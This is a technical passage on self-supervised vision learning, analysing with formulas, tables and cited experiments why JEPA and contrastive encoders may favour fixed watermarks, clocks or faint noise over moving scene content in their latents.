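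A finite collection of backgrounds falls between these cases, because an encoder that uses only the background can produce at most one distinct latent per background. With tens of thousands of episodes, a test on a much smaller batch cannot distinguish these latents from a continuous distribution. The test could detect the difference if there were only ten watermarks, so a small set of watermarks could not account for a whole Gaussian latent on its own, although it could still account for part of the variance.

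### When the scene is just as predictable

The theorem gives the fixed pattern no advantage over the scene if the scene is also fully predictable. Suppose a robot arm moves exactly as instructed and the predictor receives the instruction. A latent that holds the arm's position then determines the next latent, so $\nu$ and the prediction error can both be zero, just as they can for the fixed pattern.

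The red dot in the three-dot experiment is a case of this kind, because the predictor receives its steps. Zhang and colleagues write that the probe errors for the three dots follow the same order as $\nu$. That is true of the stationary dot and the dot with unknown steps, but not of the red dot, whose position was as hard to recover as that of the dot with unknown steps even though its $\nu$ is zero. The theorem allows this result but does not explain it.

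Zhang and colleagues attribute the choice between tied solutions to the implicit bias of training, the tendency of gradient descent to reach some minima rather than others. One possible source of this bias is the state of the predictor early in training. Until the predictor learns how an action moves the dot, it makes errors in predicting the dot's position. It predicts a fixed pattern without error as soon as it roughly returns its input, which is a much simpler rule to learn. The encoder is changing at the same time, so it may have moved towards the pattern before the predictor can predict the dot accurately.

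In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) analyse this early phase for linear networks. They start close to a collapsed encoder, where a feature grows if the ratio of its driving force to its decaying force is above 1. This ratio is the product of two factors. One depends on the predictor, and the other is the feature's covariance between the two views divided by its variance in the input view. If the feature has equal variance in both frames, the second factor is $r$.

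With a predictor that multiplies its input by 0.97 and no masking of the target, the ratio is $r/0.97$, which is 1.03 for a fixed pattern and 0.98 for a ball with $r = 0.95$. The pattern's representation therefore grows, while the ball's shrinks towards zero. With a multiplier of 0.9, both would grow. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary in more than 800 configurations of a simple JEPA for tabular data. Their analysis has no explicit anti-collapse term, so it is only suggestive for a JEPA with VICReg or SIGReg.

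Errors in the latent could also make the loss lower for a fixed pattern than for an equally predictable arm. Suppose 2% of the variance in the latent's estimate of the arm's position is error that differs randomly from frame to frame. The predictor cannot predict this error, so the loss is at least 0.02 even if the arm itself is perfectly predictable. A fixed pattern on a clean background produces the same estimate in every frame, so it avoids this added loss except where a moving object covers it.

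### Why a faint pattern is still cheap

In the noise-copying example, copying the noise avoids the variance penalty only if the noise has a standard deviation of at least $\gamma$. If the noise were a hundred times weaker, an encoder that copied it unchanged would incur nearly the full penalty. But the encoder can multiply the noise by 100, which removes the penalty and keeps the prediction error at zero because the amplified value is still the same in the next frame.

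More generally, multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change its correlation between frames. VICReg and SIGReg measure the variance of the latents and never that of the pixels, so once the encoder has scaled a feature to unit variance, nothing in the loss depends on how faint it was in the image. (A loss on pixels is different, since a feature that changes the pixels very little contributes very little to it.)

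A pattern's faintness matters only if other changes in the image make it hard to read. For example, suppose a watermark raises some pixels by $a$ grey levels and lowers the others by $a$, on a scale from 0 to 255, with the signs reversed in half of the clips. Every pixel also has independent random noise with standard deviation $s$, which changes from frame to frame.

An encoder that has learned the watermark can add up the pixels it raises and subtract the pixels it lowers. With $N$ pixels, the watermark contributes $aN$ to the result, or $-aN$ in the clips with reversed signs. The noise partly cancels and contributes only about $s\sqrt{N}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

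$$\frac{aN}{s\sqrt{N}} = \frac{a\sqrt{N}}{s}.$$

A 224-by-224-pixel image has $N = 50{,}176$, so $\sqrt{N}$ is 224. With a watermark of one grey level and noise of ten, the ratio is 22.4. A person would be unlikely to notice the watermark, but this weighted sum gives its sign almost without error.

The signal-to-noise ratio $q$ also determines the prediction error when the encoder encodes the watermark. The correlation between frames is $r = q^2/(1+q^2)$, and the error is again $1 - r^2$.

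| Amplitude (grey levels) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation between frames | Prediction error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 22.4 | 0.998 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 0.992 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.953 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.834 | 0.305 |

Encoding the ball, with $r = 0.95$, gives a loss of 0.0975. Encoding the watermark gives a lower loss until its amplitude falls below about 0.2 grey levels, which is far too faint for anyone to see in the image.

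### The limits of this calculation

The factor $\sqrt{N}$ applies only if the encoder has learned the pattern. An encoder applies the same weights to every clip, so it can learn a watermark that recurs in many clips, but not random noise that is fixed within each clip and changes between clips. If that noise has independent pixels with standard deviation $a$, any weighted sum of the pixels has a correlation between frames of only $a^2/(a^2+s^2)$. With $a = 1$ and $s = 10$, that is about 0.01, which is almost useless to a predictor. Klindt and colleagues show that if everything is Gaussian, nonlinear functions can only lower the correlation.

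New noise works as a shortcut when little else in the image changes. On the plain background of the ball clip, $s$ is close to zero, so even very faint fixed noise has a correlation near 1. The artificial scenes in the previous section are similar, so their results with weak noise don't imply that equally weak, never-repeated noise would have the same effect in grainy camera footage.

The calculation also treats the changes in different pixels as independent, which is rarely true of video. Suppose the image consists of 196 square blocks of 256 pixels, and the random changes move all the pixels in a block up or down together. If the watermark is also uniform within each block, there are effectively only 196 measurements, so the signal-to-noise ratio for one grey level falls from 22.4 to 1.4 and the prediction error rises to 0.56. A fine-grained watermark would have a much higher signal-to-noise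 ratio in the same video, because subtracting neighbouring pixels removes the shared changes and keeps the watermark. Only changes from frame to frame count as noise here, because content that stays constant within a clip, such as a wall, does not make the next value harder to predict.

Rounding can erase a faint pattern. Image files usually store whole grey levels, so if someone adds 0.2 levels to a finished image and saves it again, every pixel rounds back to its old value. But if the pattern is present before the camera rounds its measurements, noise of ten grey levels pushes some pixels over a rounding boundary and keeps others below it, so the pattern survives in the average. Rounding adds only about 1/12 to a noise variance of 100.

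The effect of compression is harder to account for. Zhang and colleagues compressed the DROID videos for training and report a median fidelity of 33.75 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5.2 grey levels per pixel. If this error were independent of the watermark, it would raise the total noise from 10 to 11.3 grey levels and reduce the signal-to-noise ratio only from 22.4 to 19.8. But compression saves space by dropping weak detail, so it may remove a faint, fine-grained watermark rather than just add noise to it. A faint brightness gradient across the whole frame is more likely to survive.

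Amplification is less of an obstacle. A pattern ten times fainter needs ten times the total gain, but five layers can supply that if each amplifies by about 1.6. Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which would rise a hundredfold if a single layer supplied all the extra gain. For the watermark in the table, though, the weights start out tiny because thousands of pixels contribute to the sum. Noise would probably make the watermark useless before the penalty became too large.

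Training time is a more serious limit, because the encoder has to learn to detect the pattern before it can amplify it. In the equations of De Melo Costa and colleagues, the amplitude of a noiseless feature cancels out of the ratio that determines whether the feature grows, but it still affects how fast. When the feature is faint, its growth rate near collapse is roughly the driving force minus the decaying force. Both are proportional to the square of the amplitude, so a feature with a tenth of the amplitude takes about a hundred times as long to grow. In a short training run, a faint pattern might never reach the latent, even if using it would lower the loss.

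The encoder's architecture can add to this delay. A vision transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 1.6 per patch for the one-level watermark. The ratio reaches 22.4 only once later layers learn to combine all 196 patches.

### The same bias filters out unpredictable noise

The same preference helps a JEPA to leave out camera grain and flickering leaves, which are usually useless for later tasks.

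Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, work this out for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row. Each feature in their model has two properties. Its covariance $\lambda$ measures how strongly it varies together in the input and the target. Its regression coefficient $\rho$ is that covariance divided by the feature's variance in the input, so noise lowers it. They compare a JEPA that stops gradients through the target with a masked autoencoder (MAE), and derive the weight that an encoder with $L$ layers finally gives to each feature:

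$$w_{\text{JEPA}} = \rho^{L}, \qquad w_{\text{MAE}} = \rho^{L/(L+1)}.$$

In a five-layer encoder, a noisy feature with $\rho = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.03 in the JEPA and 0.56 in the MAE. A feature with $\rho = 1$ gets a weight of 1 in both. The JEPA therefore nearly eliminates the noisy feature, and this effect is stronger in deeper encoders.

The MAE and the JEPA can also learn features in different orders. Littwin and colleagues trained five-layer linear networks on artificial data in which the features with the highest covariance had the lowest regression coefficients. The MAE learned the features with high covariance first, while the JEPA started with those with high regression coefficients.

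A JEPA can therefore learn a faint feature before a stronger one if the faint feature is less noisy. For example, a strong but noisy feature might have $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and a weaker, noiseless one $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$. The weaker feature then has a quarter of the stronger one's variance in the input. With five layers and starting weights of 0.01, Littwin and colleagues' equation for the JEPA gives about 8,100 units of time for the weaker feature to reach 90% of its final weight, and about 16,400 for the stronger one. For the MAE, the stronger feature takes about half as long as the weaker one. If the starting weights are 0.00001, however, the JEPA also learns the stronger feature first, because the time then depends mainly on covariance.

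Littwin and colleagues apply their theory to videos made of fixed images whose brightness varies over time, with noise on top. If $v$ is one of these images, $\gamma_v$ the correlation of its brightness between frames and $\sigma_v$ the noise along it, then

$$\lambda = \gamma_v \lVert v\rVert^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{\gamma_v \lVert v\rVert^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

The watermark of one grey level fits this model with $\gamma_v = 1$, because its sign is constant throughout a clip. Its $\rho$ is 0.998, the same as the correlation in the table, so a five-layer JEPA would give it a weight of 0.99. The filter that removes unpredictable noise therefore leaves the watermark almost unchanged. Littwin and colleagues suggest that the bias may help explain why JEPAs are vulnerable to "spurious or slow features".

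In this model, however, the watermark isn't amplified relative to the scene. No feature with $\rho$ at or below 1 gets a weight above 1, so a pattern that is faint in the image stays faint in the latent. VICReg and SIGReg reward amplification through a term that pushes each number in the latent toward a set variance, and this model has no such term. This suggests that faint patterns may be less of a danger for JEPAs that avoid collapse without one, although real encoders are nonlinear and may behave differently.

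### A guarantee that leaves out fixed patterns

In *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) study a harder case where the useful part of the scene also moves partly at random. Both this random movement and the noise make the next frame less predictable, so it isn't obvious that training can keep the movement and discard the noise. Mikulasch and Zenke prove that the latent retains the useful part, which they call the signal, in a form that a linear probe can read.

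In the model, each image is a function of the signal and the nuisance, which is everything other than the signal. A context, such as the earlier frames, helps predict the signal. The central assumption is that once the signal is known, the context gives no further information about the nuisance. The version for Gaussian predictions also assumes that the signal's random changes are Gaussian and that training reaches the ideal optimum of its objective.

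The theorem gives no guarantee for clips with a fixed pattern. Its central assumption holds for a resampled pattern, which earlier frames don't help predict, but fails for a fixed pattern, which they reveal completely. Classifying the fixed pattern as part of the signal doesn't make the theorem apply, because the proof requires every direction of the signal to keep some randomness once the context is known, and a fixed pattern has none. If the pattern's strength also varies continuously between clips, the earlier frames contain infinite information about it, whereas the proof requires a finite amount.

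A pattern that drifts slightly at random could count as signal. The theorem would then guarantee that the latent keeps both the pattern and the ball, as long as it has enough dimensions for both. This is more reassuring than the experiments with fixed patterns, but the objective is different: it rewards spread in the latent without fixing the variance. At the optimum, an independent Gaussian feature with correlation $r$ contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2)$ to the quantity that training maximises. The ball, with $r = 0.95$, contributes 1.16, and a pattern with $r = 0.998$ contributes 2.76. Keeping both is best, but if the latent has room for only one, keeping the pattern gives the higher total.

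Mikulasch and Zenke tested the theory on a simulated hopping robot. They added random changes in the robot's colour, the background contrast and the background noise, drawn afresh at every time step. Linear probes could recover the robot's state from the latents of every predictive model they trained. When they added a decoder to reconstruct the image, the latents encoded parts of the random changes and the probes could no longer recover the robot's state.

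These results agree with the dot experiment, where JEPAs performed well despite resampled noise. In a separate simulation, Mikulasch and Zenke let the nuisance depend mildly on the context, and the signal mostly remained readable. A fixed pattern violates independence much more severely, because it depends completely on the context.

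## Why the pattern displaces the scene

Levy and colleagues attribute the ball's disappearance from the latent to competition. In their account, the latent holds limited information, and training fills it with the combination of features that best predicts the latent's own future. A fixed pattern adds nothing to the prediction error, but without that limit an encoder could record both the pattern and the ball.

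### How training chooses between sets of features

Levy and colleagues measure information in bits, so a feature with two equally likely values carries one bit and one with eight carries three. They assume that every encoder exactly matches the distribution that the anti-collapse term prescribes and stores its latents at the same numerical precision. Every latent then carries the same number of bits, which they assume is fewer than the image contains.

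They call a set of features feasible if some encoder can represent all of them and together they carry exactly the required number of bits. Adding a feature with new information therefore means removing something else. Among the feasible sets, an ideally trained encoder represents one that satisfies

$$S^\star \in \underset{S\ \text{feasible}}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

Here $Y_t(S)$ is the values of the features in frame $t$, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information one group of values carries about another. The best set is the one whose present values carry the most information about its own next values. Levy and colleagues call it the predictive closure.

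Suppose the latent of the ball clip holds 6 bits. The ball's position also carries 6 bits, and knowing it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next position. A latent that records only the ball scores 5. The fixed noise carries far more than 6 bits, and any 6 of them are the same in the next frame, so a latent that records only noise scores 6. A mixture of noise and a rough position for the ball scores less than 6 if the rough position is at all uncertain. The best latent therefore leaves out the ball completely, although the ball was only slightly harder to predict. (If the ball's next position were certain, the sets would tie, and the formula would not determine which one the encoder represents.)

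The proof starts from the fact that the anti-collapse term has the same value for every encoder that matches the target distribution, so only the prediction error can separate them. Levy and colleagues assume that the best predictor's errors are Gaussian, with the same variance $\sigma$ in each of the latent's $k$ numbers. The lowest possible prediction error is then $k\sigma$, and the information shared by consecutive latents is

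$$I = H(P) - \tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma) - c,$$

where $H(P)$ is the fixed information content of the latent and $c$ is a constant that depends on the precision. A smaller error therefore means more shared information. The last step replaces the latents with features, which is possible because the latent and the full set of features readable from it determine each other. Without the Gaussian assumption, reducing the error only raises a lower bound on the shared information.

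An equivalent version of the formula minimises the sum of two quantities:

$$H\big(Y_{t+1}(S)\mid X_t\big) + I\big(X_t;\,Y_{t+1}(S)\mid Y_t(S)\big).$$

The left-hand quantity, aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty about the features' next values that remains even when the whole current image is known. The other, predictive leakage, is the information about those values that the image contains but the chosen features do not. If the encoder receives one frame at a time, the ball's speed is invisible, so the resulting uncertainty about its next position is aleatoric. If the encoder receives three frames together, the speed is visible, and a latent that records the position but not the speed has leakage. Recording the speed too would remove that leakage but take up more room in the latent.

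A fixed pattern adds to neither quantity, because its next values are the same as its current ones. A resampled pattern adds all its bits to the aleatoric uncertainty. Levy and colleagues use this difference to explain the earlier experiments with fixed and resampled noise.

### Three experiments with image collages

The formula makes predictions about more than noise, and Levy and colleagues tested three of them on sequences of collages made from CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained JEPAs with SIGReg and a latent of three numbers, using three random seeds per setting. They then used small nonlinear probes to predict yes-or-no properties of new collages from the frozen latent, such as whether a particular photograph was present. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

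In one experiment, each frame contains two photographs and a small patch that is either green or red. Between frames, a new photograph replaces one of the two. With probability $q$, the left photograph is replaced if the patch is green and the right one if it is red. Otherwise the choice is random. The patch's next colour is always random, and each photograph has an even chance of being replaced whatever the value of $q$, so changing $q$ changes only how well the patch's colour predicts which photograph will be replaced.

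The probe read the light more accurately as $q$ rose, which agrees with the formula. The light takes one bit to encode at every setting, but it adds to the shared information only what it provides about which photograph will go. That amount is zero at $q=0$, about 0.19 bits at $q=0.5$, and one bit at $q=1$. If the light were judged only by how well it predicts itself, it would have no value at any setting.

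Another experiment used four photographs in two pairs, A with B and C with D. In each step, a photograph might be copied to its partner's position; otherwise, a new one appeared there. For A and B, the copying probabilities were 1 in one direction and 0.6 in the other. For C and D, one probability was 0.9, and the researchers raised the other from 0.6 to 1. The average for C and D therefore rose from 0.75 to 0.95, while the average for A and B stayed at 0.8.

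As C and D became better at predicting each other, the latent encoded more about them and less about A and B, although A and B had not changed. In all three runs, C and D replaced A and B as the better-represented pair. Of the collage experiments, this one is most like adding a watermark to a scene, because C and D are unrelated to the pair they displace. The result does little to distinguish this theory from a simple ranking by predictability, since a ranking would also favor the more predictable pair.

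The remaining experiment replaces C and D with a cycle of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs, each of which may be copied to the next position. The average copying probability is 0.93 in the cycle, whatever its length, and 0.85 for A and B, so photographs in the cycle would always rank higher individually. The set-level account predicts that this order reverses as the cycle gets longer, because the encoder has room for only two photographs. It can hold a whole cycle of two and both of its copying links, but if it holds two neighbours from a cycle of sixteen, the latent contains both ends of only one link.

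The probes' average accuracy for the cycle fell with every increase in length, in all three runs. That decline alone is weak evidence, because almost any theory predicts that an encoder with limited capacity would do worse on average over sixteen photographs than over two. The reversal at sixteen photographs is stronger evidence. At that length, the latent represented A and B better than even the best-represented position in the cycle, which should have been represented well if the encoder had simply kept two photographs from the cycle.

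Levy and colleagues kept the cycle's total area constant by shrinking its photographs from 90 pixels across to 32 as their number grew. They acknowledge that smaller pictures may be harder for the encoder to process, which could produce the same reversal. The reversal depends on the weight of the anti-collapse term, and appeared in only one of three runs at half the usual weight. The traffic-light result and the switch between pairs held at half, normal and double weight.

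The networks did learn to predict. Levy and colleagues tested whether the predicted latent was closer to the latent of the real next frame than to that of a frame that couldn't have come next. It was in 77.1% of cases for the traffic light at $q=1$, and in 88.9% to 97.0% for the two pairs, compared with about 50% when they shuffled the predictions.

Levy and colleagues draw conclusions only about the direction of each effect and leave its size in large JEPAs trained on natural data to future work. Their proof also describes an ideally trained encoder, while the encoders they trained only approximate the target distribution. In a related experiment, where the predictor received one of the photographs directly, A became easier to read and B became harder to read. The theory doesn't explain this, because A and B are valuable only as a pair.

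### How much room an overlay can take

If this account is right, a pattern can displace only as many bits of information about the scene as it carries itself. Levy and colleagues did not test logos or clocks, so the predictions for these are inferences from their formula. The table shows how much information several overlays carry on a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, assuming the encoder can read them perfectly and clips are equally likely to start at any time of day.

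| Overlay | Bits in one frame | Bits it reveals about the overlay in the next frame |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same logo in every clip | 0 | 0 |
| One of eight equally common logos | 3 | 3 |
| Clock showing seconds, 1 frame per second | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Clock showing seconds, 24 frames per second | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| Clock that also numbers the frames, 24 per second | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Fixed noise, each pixel slightly lighter or darker | 50,176 | 50,176 |
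| The same noise resampled for every frame | 50,176 | 0 |

The capacity of a latent depends on its precision. A number with a standard Gaussian distribution carries about 5.4 bits when rounded to the nearest tenth. At that precision, the three numbers in the collage experiments hold about 16 bits, and a latent of 512 numbers holds about 2,750.

A logo that appears in every clip carries no information, so recording it gains nothing. Recording which of eight logos appears would take 3 bits, a serious loss of capacity in the small latent but a negligible one in the large latent. A clock would fill the small latent almost exactly but take up less than 1% of the large one. Only the noise has enough information to fill both.

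For very faint noise, the number in the table is too high, consistent with the earlier calculation. With fixed noise of one grey level under changing camera grain of ten grey levels, the shared information over the whole image is about 3.5 bits instead of 50,176, and the encoder would have to record a great deal of useless grain to capture those bits.

The clock's predictability depends on the frame rate. At one frame per second, each reading determines the next. At 24 frames per second, the display usually stays the same between frames, and a single frame doesn't show how long ago the last tick was. The next frame has a 1 in 24 chance of showing a tick, which leaves about 0.25 bits of uncertainty. An encoder that receives at least a full second of video at once could use the last tick to predict the next one exactly.

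The uncertain tick matters even less for the squared error that training minimises. Suppose one number in the latent follows only the final digit of the seconds, scaled to a variance of 1. Its prediction error at 24 frames per second is about 0.04, less than half the ball's 0.0975 in the earlier example. A number that varies smoothly with the time of day barely changes at a tick, so it has almost no error.

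### Displacement with room to spare

Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the VICReg encoder lost the moving dots in the three-dot experiment even though its latent had 512 numbers, far more than the dots' positions require. The theory of Levy and colleagues assumes that the image holds more information than the latent, so it does not strictly cover this case.

The likely reason is that real anti-collapse terms do not count bits. VICReg checks only that each number varies enough and that no two are correlated. Eight logos can satisfy this for at most seven numbers at once, since eight points span at most seven directions around their average. A clock can satisfy it for all 512. Let $s$ be the time in seconds since midnight, and let the latent consist of the pairs

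$$\sqrt2\cos\frac{2\pi k s}{86{,}400}, \qquad \sqrt2\sin\frac{2\pi k s}{86{,}400}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,256.$$

All 512 numbers have a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, so both of VICReg's penalties are zero. Each pair of numbers rotates by a known angle every second, so a linear predictor makes no error at one frame per second. The whole latent encodes the same 16.4 bits of clock information many times in different forms. SIGReg's penalty might be small too, because a mixture of so many waves is close to a bell curve along most random directions.

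This is a construction, not a trained network, and an encoder would have to learn to read the digits before it could produce anything similar. But it shows how an overlay can dominate a large latent without containing much information. The same construction works for a stationary dot, using waves across the width and height of the picture. Once one feature has satisfied the anti-collapse term this way, encoding a partly unpredictable ball would increase the prediction error without reducing any other part of the loss.

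*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports such a shift in a world action model, which predicts both future latents and a robot's actions. The encoder can lower its prediction error by giving moving content less weight in the latent. The researchers tracked this during training by measuring the share of the latent's variance that came from changes within a clip rather than differences between clips. This share fell quickly in a model that used a moving-average target encoder to prevent collapse. The latents still remained varied, and their effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which they spread, was 76.8. Without any protection against collapse, the rank was 1.03.

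However, this model still encoded motion. A linear probe on the frozen latent predicted the velocity of the robot's hand with an $R^2$ of 0.89 on a set of simulated tasks, and 0.76 when conditions such as lighting and background varied. The encoder was also trained to predict the robot's actions, which probably helped preserve the motion information. A falling share of variance is therefore a warning sign that information may have been lost, but does not prove it. The static content here was also mostly ordinary background, with no deliberately added overlay.

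### A cue that matters but cannot be predicted

An encoder can leave useful content out of its latent because that content is unpredictable, just as it can include predictable content that isn't useful. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tests this with a visual cue that an agent must match with its action to earn a reward. The cue is a small patch with two possible states in the corner of a 12-by-12-pixel image, on top of a wave pattern that moves by a fixed rule.

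The experiment separately varies whether the agent's actions change the patch and whether the patch affects the reward. A third setting controls how predictable an uncontrollable patch is by setting the probability that it keeps its state in the next frame. At 1 the patch never changes, and at 0.5 it is equally likely to change or stay the same. A patch that determines the reward does so equally at every probability, so an encoder that drops it only at 0.5 must be doing so because the patch is unpredictable, not because it is unimportant.

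Pendharkar trained identical encoders with 128-dimensional latents on six objectives and added a reference trained on the true state of the cue. The JEPAs used VICReg-style penalties and a moving-average target, and one JEPA's predictor also received the action as input. Two other objectives used an added module to predict the action from the latents, and another predicted the reward. The table shows linear-probe accuracy for the coin-toss cue, averaged over three seeds, with the agent acting at random. The gridworld is a second environment, with an agent marker on a drifting texture.

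| Training objective | Corner patch on waves | Gridworld |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| JEPA that receives the action | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| JEPA based on controllability | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics (working out the action) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| JEPA with reward labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True cue as the label | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, so every predictive objective without reward labels lost the cue in the wave images. A linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, so Pendharkar also trained a small neural network to estimate the mutual information between cue and latent. For the wave images, the estimate was 0.00 nats in these models and 0.69 nats, or one bit, in the models that kept the cue. In the gridworld, the estimates were higher, up to 0.16 nats, and varied a lot between seeds. Pendharkar attributes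 this to random actions that happened to carry some information about the cue.

The encoders that lost the cue in the wave images had not collapsed, as their effective rank was 38 to 42. Enlarging the ordinary JEPA's latent from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised its accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56, even though the cue is a single bit. This fits the idea that an encoder can fill a large latent with further versions of what it already predicts well.

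As expected, the JEPA encoded the cue more reliably when it was predictable. In a third environment with a similar cue, the cue could be decoded from the JEPA's representation with an accuracy of 1.00 when it stayed constant within each sequence and 0.61 when it was random. Accuracy for the random cue varied widely between seeds, and it was about 0.52 in the same environment in the test of different latent sizes. The reconstruction model kept the cue whether it was constant or random.

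Reconstruction also kept every irrelevant patch, whereas the JEPA with reward labels kept only patches that affected the reward. Reward labels for 5% of the training steps were enough for an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.77 at 2% and 0.72 at 1%. In practice, someone must know what the reward is, and self-supervised training normally lacks that information.

Unpredictability alone doesn't explain one result. When the agent's action controlled the patch, a JEPA that received the action had all the information it needed to predict the next state, but it still scored 0.51. This contradicts Pendharkar's introduction, which says that every objective keeps relevant features the agent controls. The moving background was also fully predictable, so the formula of Levy and colleagues gives a tie between the patch and the background, and the model learned the background. Training also favored a stationary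 dot over one with known steps.

These images are tiny and artificial, and Pendharkar states that they show the failure can occur, not how often it occurs in natural data. The study also had no untrained network as a control, so it does not show whether training removed the cue or the encoder never captured it. Reconstruction succeeded with the same encoder, so the cue was at least possible to read.

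### Ranking features singly or comparing sets

Most other explanations are based on how each feature behaves on its own. Sobal and colleagues emphasise how slowly a feature changes. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) traces the preference for slow features to a long line of predictive methods designed to find them, and cites theoretical work in which the slowest features minimise an idealised loss. Littwin and colleagues assign each feature a regression coefficient, and De Melo Costa and colleagues assign each a ratio that determines whether it can grow early in training.

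These scores are enough when features evolve independently, because each feature then adds the same amount of shared information whatever else the latent contains. If all features also take up equal room and $k$ of them fit, the best set is the $k$ most predictable ones. If they take up different amounts of room, the encoder has to find the combination that fits in the latent and adds the most shared information. A watermark unrelated to the scene is usually independent of it, so ranking features and comparing sets give the same result: a perfectly predictable watermark is favored over a partly random ball.

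They disagree when one feature helps predict another, as in the traffic light and long cycle experiments. The traffic light experiment is cleaner evidence because the light looks the same in every setting.

Pendharkar's cue could provide another test. It determines the reward, but the reward never appears in the image, so the cue does not help predict anything a JEPA might record. Suppose the image also showed a running score that rises whenever the agent earns a reward. The cue and the action would then determine the next score. Keeping the cue would therefore help an encoder that kept the score predict its next value, but a ranking by self-prediction would still discard the cue.

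The same reasoning applies to overlays that describe the scene. A speed display on dashcam footage helps predict how fast the road will move past, so the display and the motion could support each other instead of competing. The score in Pong is more weakly connected to the ball. Over clips of only four frames, the ball's position would rarely help predict the score, which may be why the default model kept the score and lost the ball.

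Neither approach makes slowness valuable in itself. Levy and colleagues point out that what counts as slow depends on the time between frames, since a feature that hardly changes over a short step may be unrecognisable after a long one. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this from their stacked JEPAs, in which the upper level predicts in longer steps. In a simulated ant walking through a maze, the joints and body change about eight times faster than the ant's position. The upper level kept the position about as well as the lower level, but a probe read the body's state less well from it.

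The upper level showed little of this selectivity in environments where the fastest features were only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the slowest. Zhang and colleagues add that a difference in speed doesn't prove a difference in predictability, because a fast, regular movement can be easy to predict. Under the set-level account, for example, an overlay that flashes in a steady rhythm is as predictable as a motionless watermark if a single frame shows where the overlay is in its cycle.

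## How a few shared bits satisfy contrastive training

In contrastive learning, the encoder only has to make two views of the same image recognisable as a pair among views of other images. It can do this using anything the two views share, if that differs enough between images. A mark that encodes 10 or 15 random bits is almost enough by itself, although a typical latent can hold far more.

### The InfoNCE loss

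SimCLR, MoCo and many other contrastive methods minimise a version of a loss called InfoNCE. It compares a view $x$ of an image with $N$ candidates. One candidate is its partner $x^+$, the other half of the positive pair. The remaining $N-1$ candidates, written $x_i^-$, are views of other images and are called negatives. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) write the loss for $x$ as

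$$\ell = -\ln\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}.$$

Here $s^+$ is the cosine similarity between the latent $f(x)$ and the partner's latent $f(x^+)$, and $s_i^-$ is the similarity between $f(x)$ and a negative's latent. The encoder $f$ scales every latent to length 1. The similarity is 1 when two latents are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The exponential turns each similarity into a positive score. The numerator is the partner's score and the denominator is the sum of all $N$ scores, so the fraction works as the probability of picking the partner out of the candidates, and the loss is zero when that probability is 1.

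The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in similarity matters. A partner with similarity 1 scores about 148 times as much as a negative with similarity 0 when $\tau$ is 0.2, and about 485 million times as much when $\tau$ is 0.05.

SimCLR applies this loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, and discards the head after training. Probes take the latent from before the head as input, so a feature missing from the head's output may still be present in the latent.

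### What a shared mark is worth

Suppose every image contains a mark that encodes a random $k$-bit code, independent of the codes in other images, and the mark is visible in both views of the image. An encoder that uses only the mark gives the same latent to all images with the same code and well-separated latents to images with different codes. Two views of the same image always share a code, while each of the $N-1$ negatives matches it with probability $1/2^k$, so on average $(N-1)/2^k$ negatives match by chance.

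At a low temperature, negatives with a different code have negligible scores, and those with the same code score exactly as much as the partner. The encoder can then only guess among the matching candidates, which gives a loss of about

$$\ell \approx \ln\!\left(1+\frac{N-1}{2^k}\right).$$

The table uses $N = 1024$. The last column gives the share of images for which no negative has the same code.

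| Bits | Example of a mark | Approximate loss | Images with no matching negative |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | The same logo on every image | 6.93 | 0% |
| 3 | One of 8 logos | 4.86 | 0% |
| 5 | One of 32 logos | 3.50 | 0% |
| 10 | One of 1,024 serial numbers | 0.69 | 37% |
| 15 | One of 32,768 serial numbers | 0.03 | 97% |
| 16.4 | A clock reading, to the second | 0.01 | 99% |

(The formula puts the average number of matches inside the logarithm, which slightly overstates the loss. At 10 bits, the exact average is about 0.57.)

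By the previous section's estimate, the clock reading would take up less than 1% of a 512-number latent, yet it removes more than 99% of the loss. The encoder has plenty of room left to record objects, but doing so would barely reduce the loss further.

Robinson and colleagues derive that the gradient for each negative's latent is proportional to its share of the total score, while the gradient for the partner's latent is proportional to one minus the partner's share. If no negative has the same code, the partner's share is nearly 1 and both gradients are close to zero. With a 15-bit mark, this happens for 97% of images, whether or not the latent contains anything about the objects in them.

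With a 5-bit mark, however, about 32 negatives still have the same code, and an encoder that also recorded objects could remove most of the remaining loss of 3.50. By this calculation alone, five bits shouldn't prevent the encoder from learning about objects, so any suppression at that level needs another explanation.

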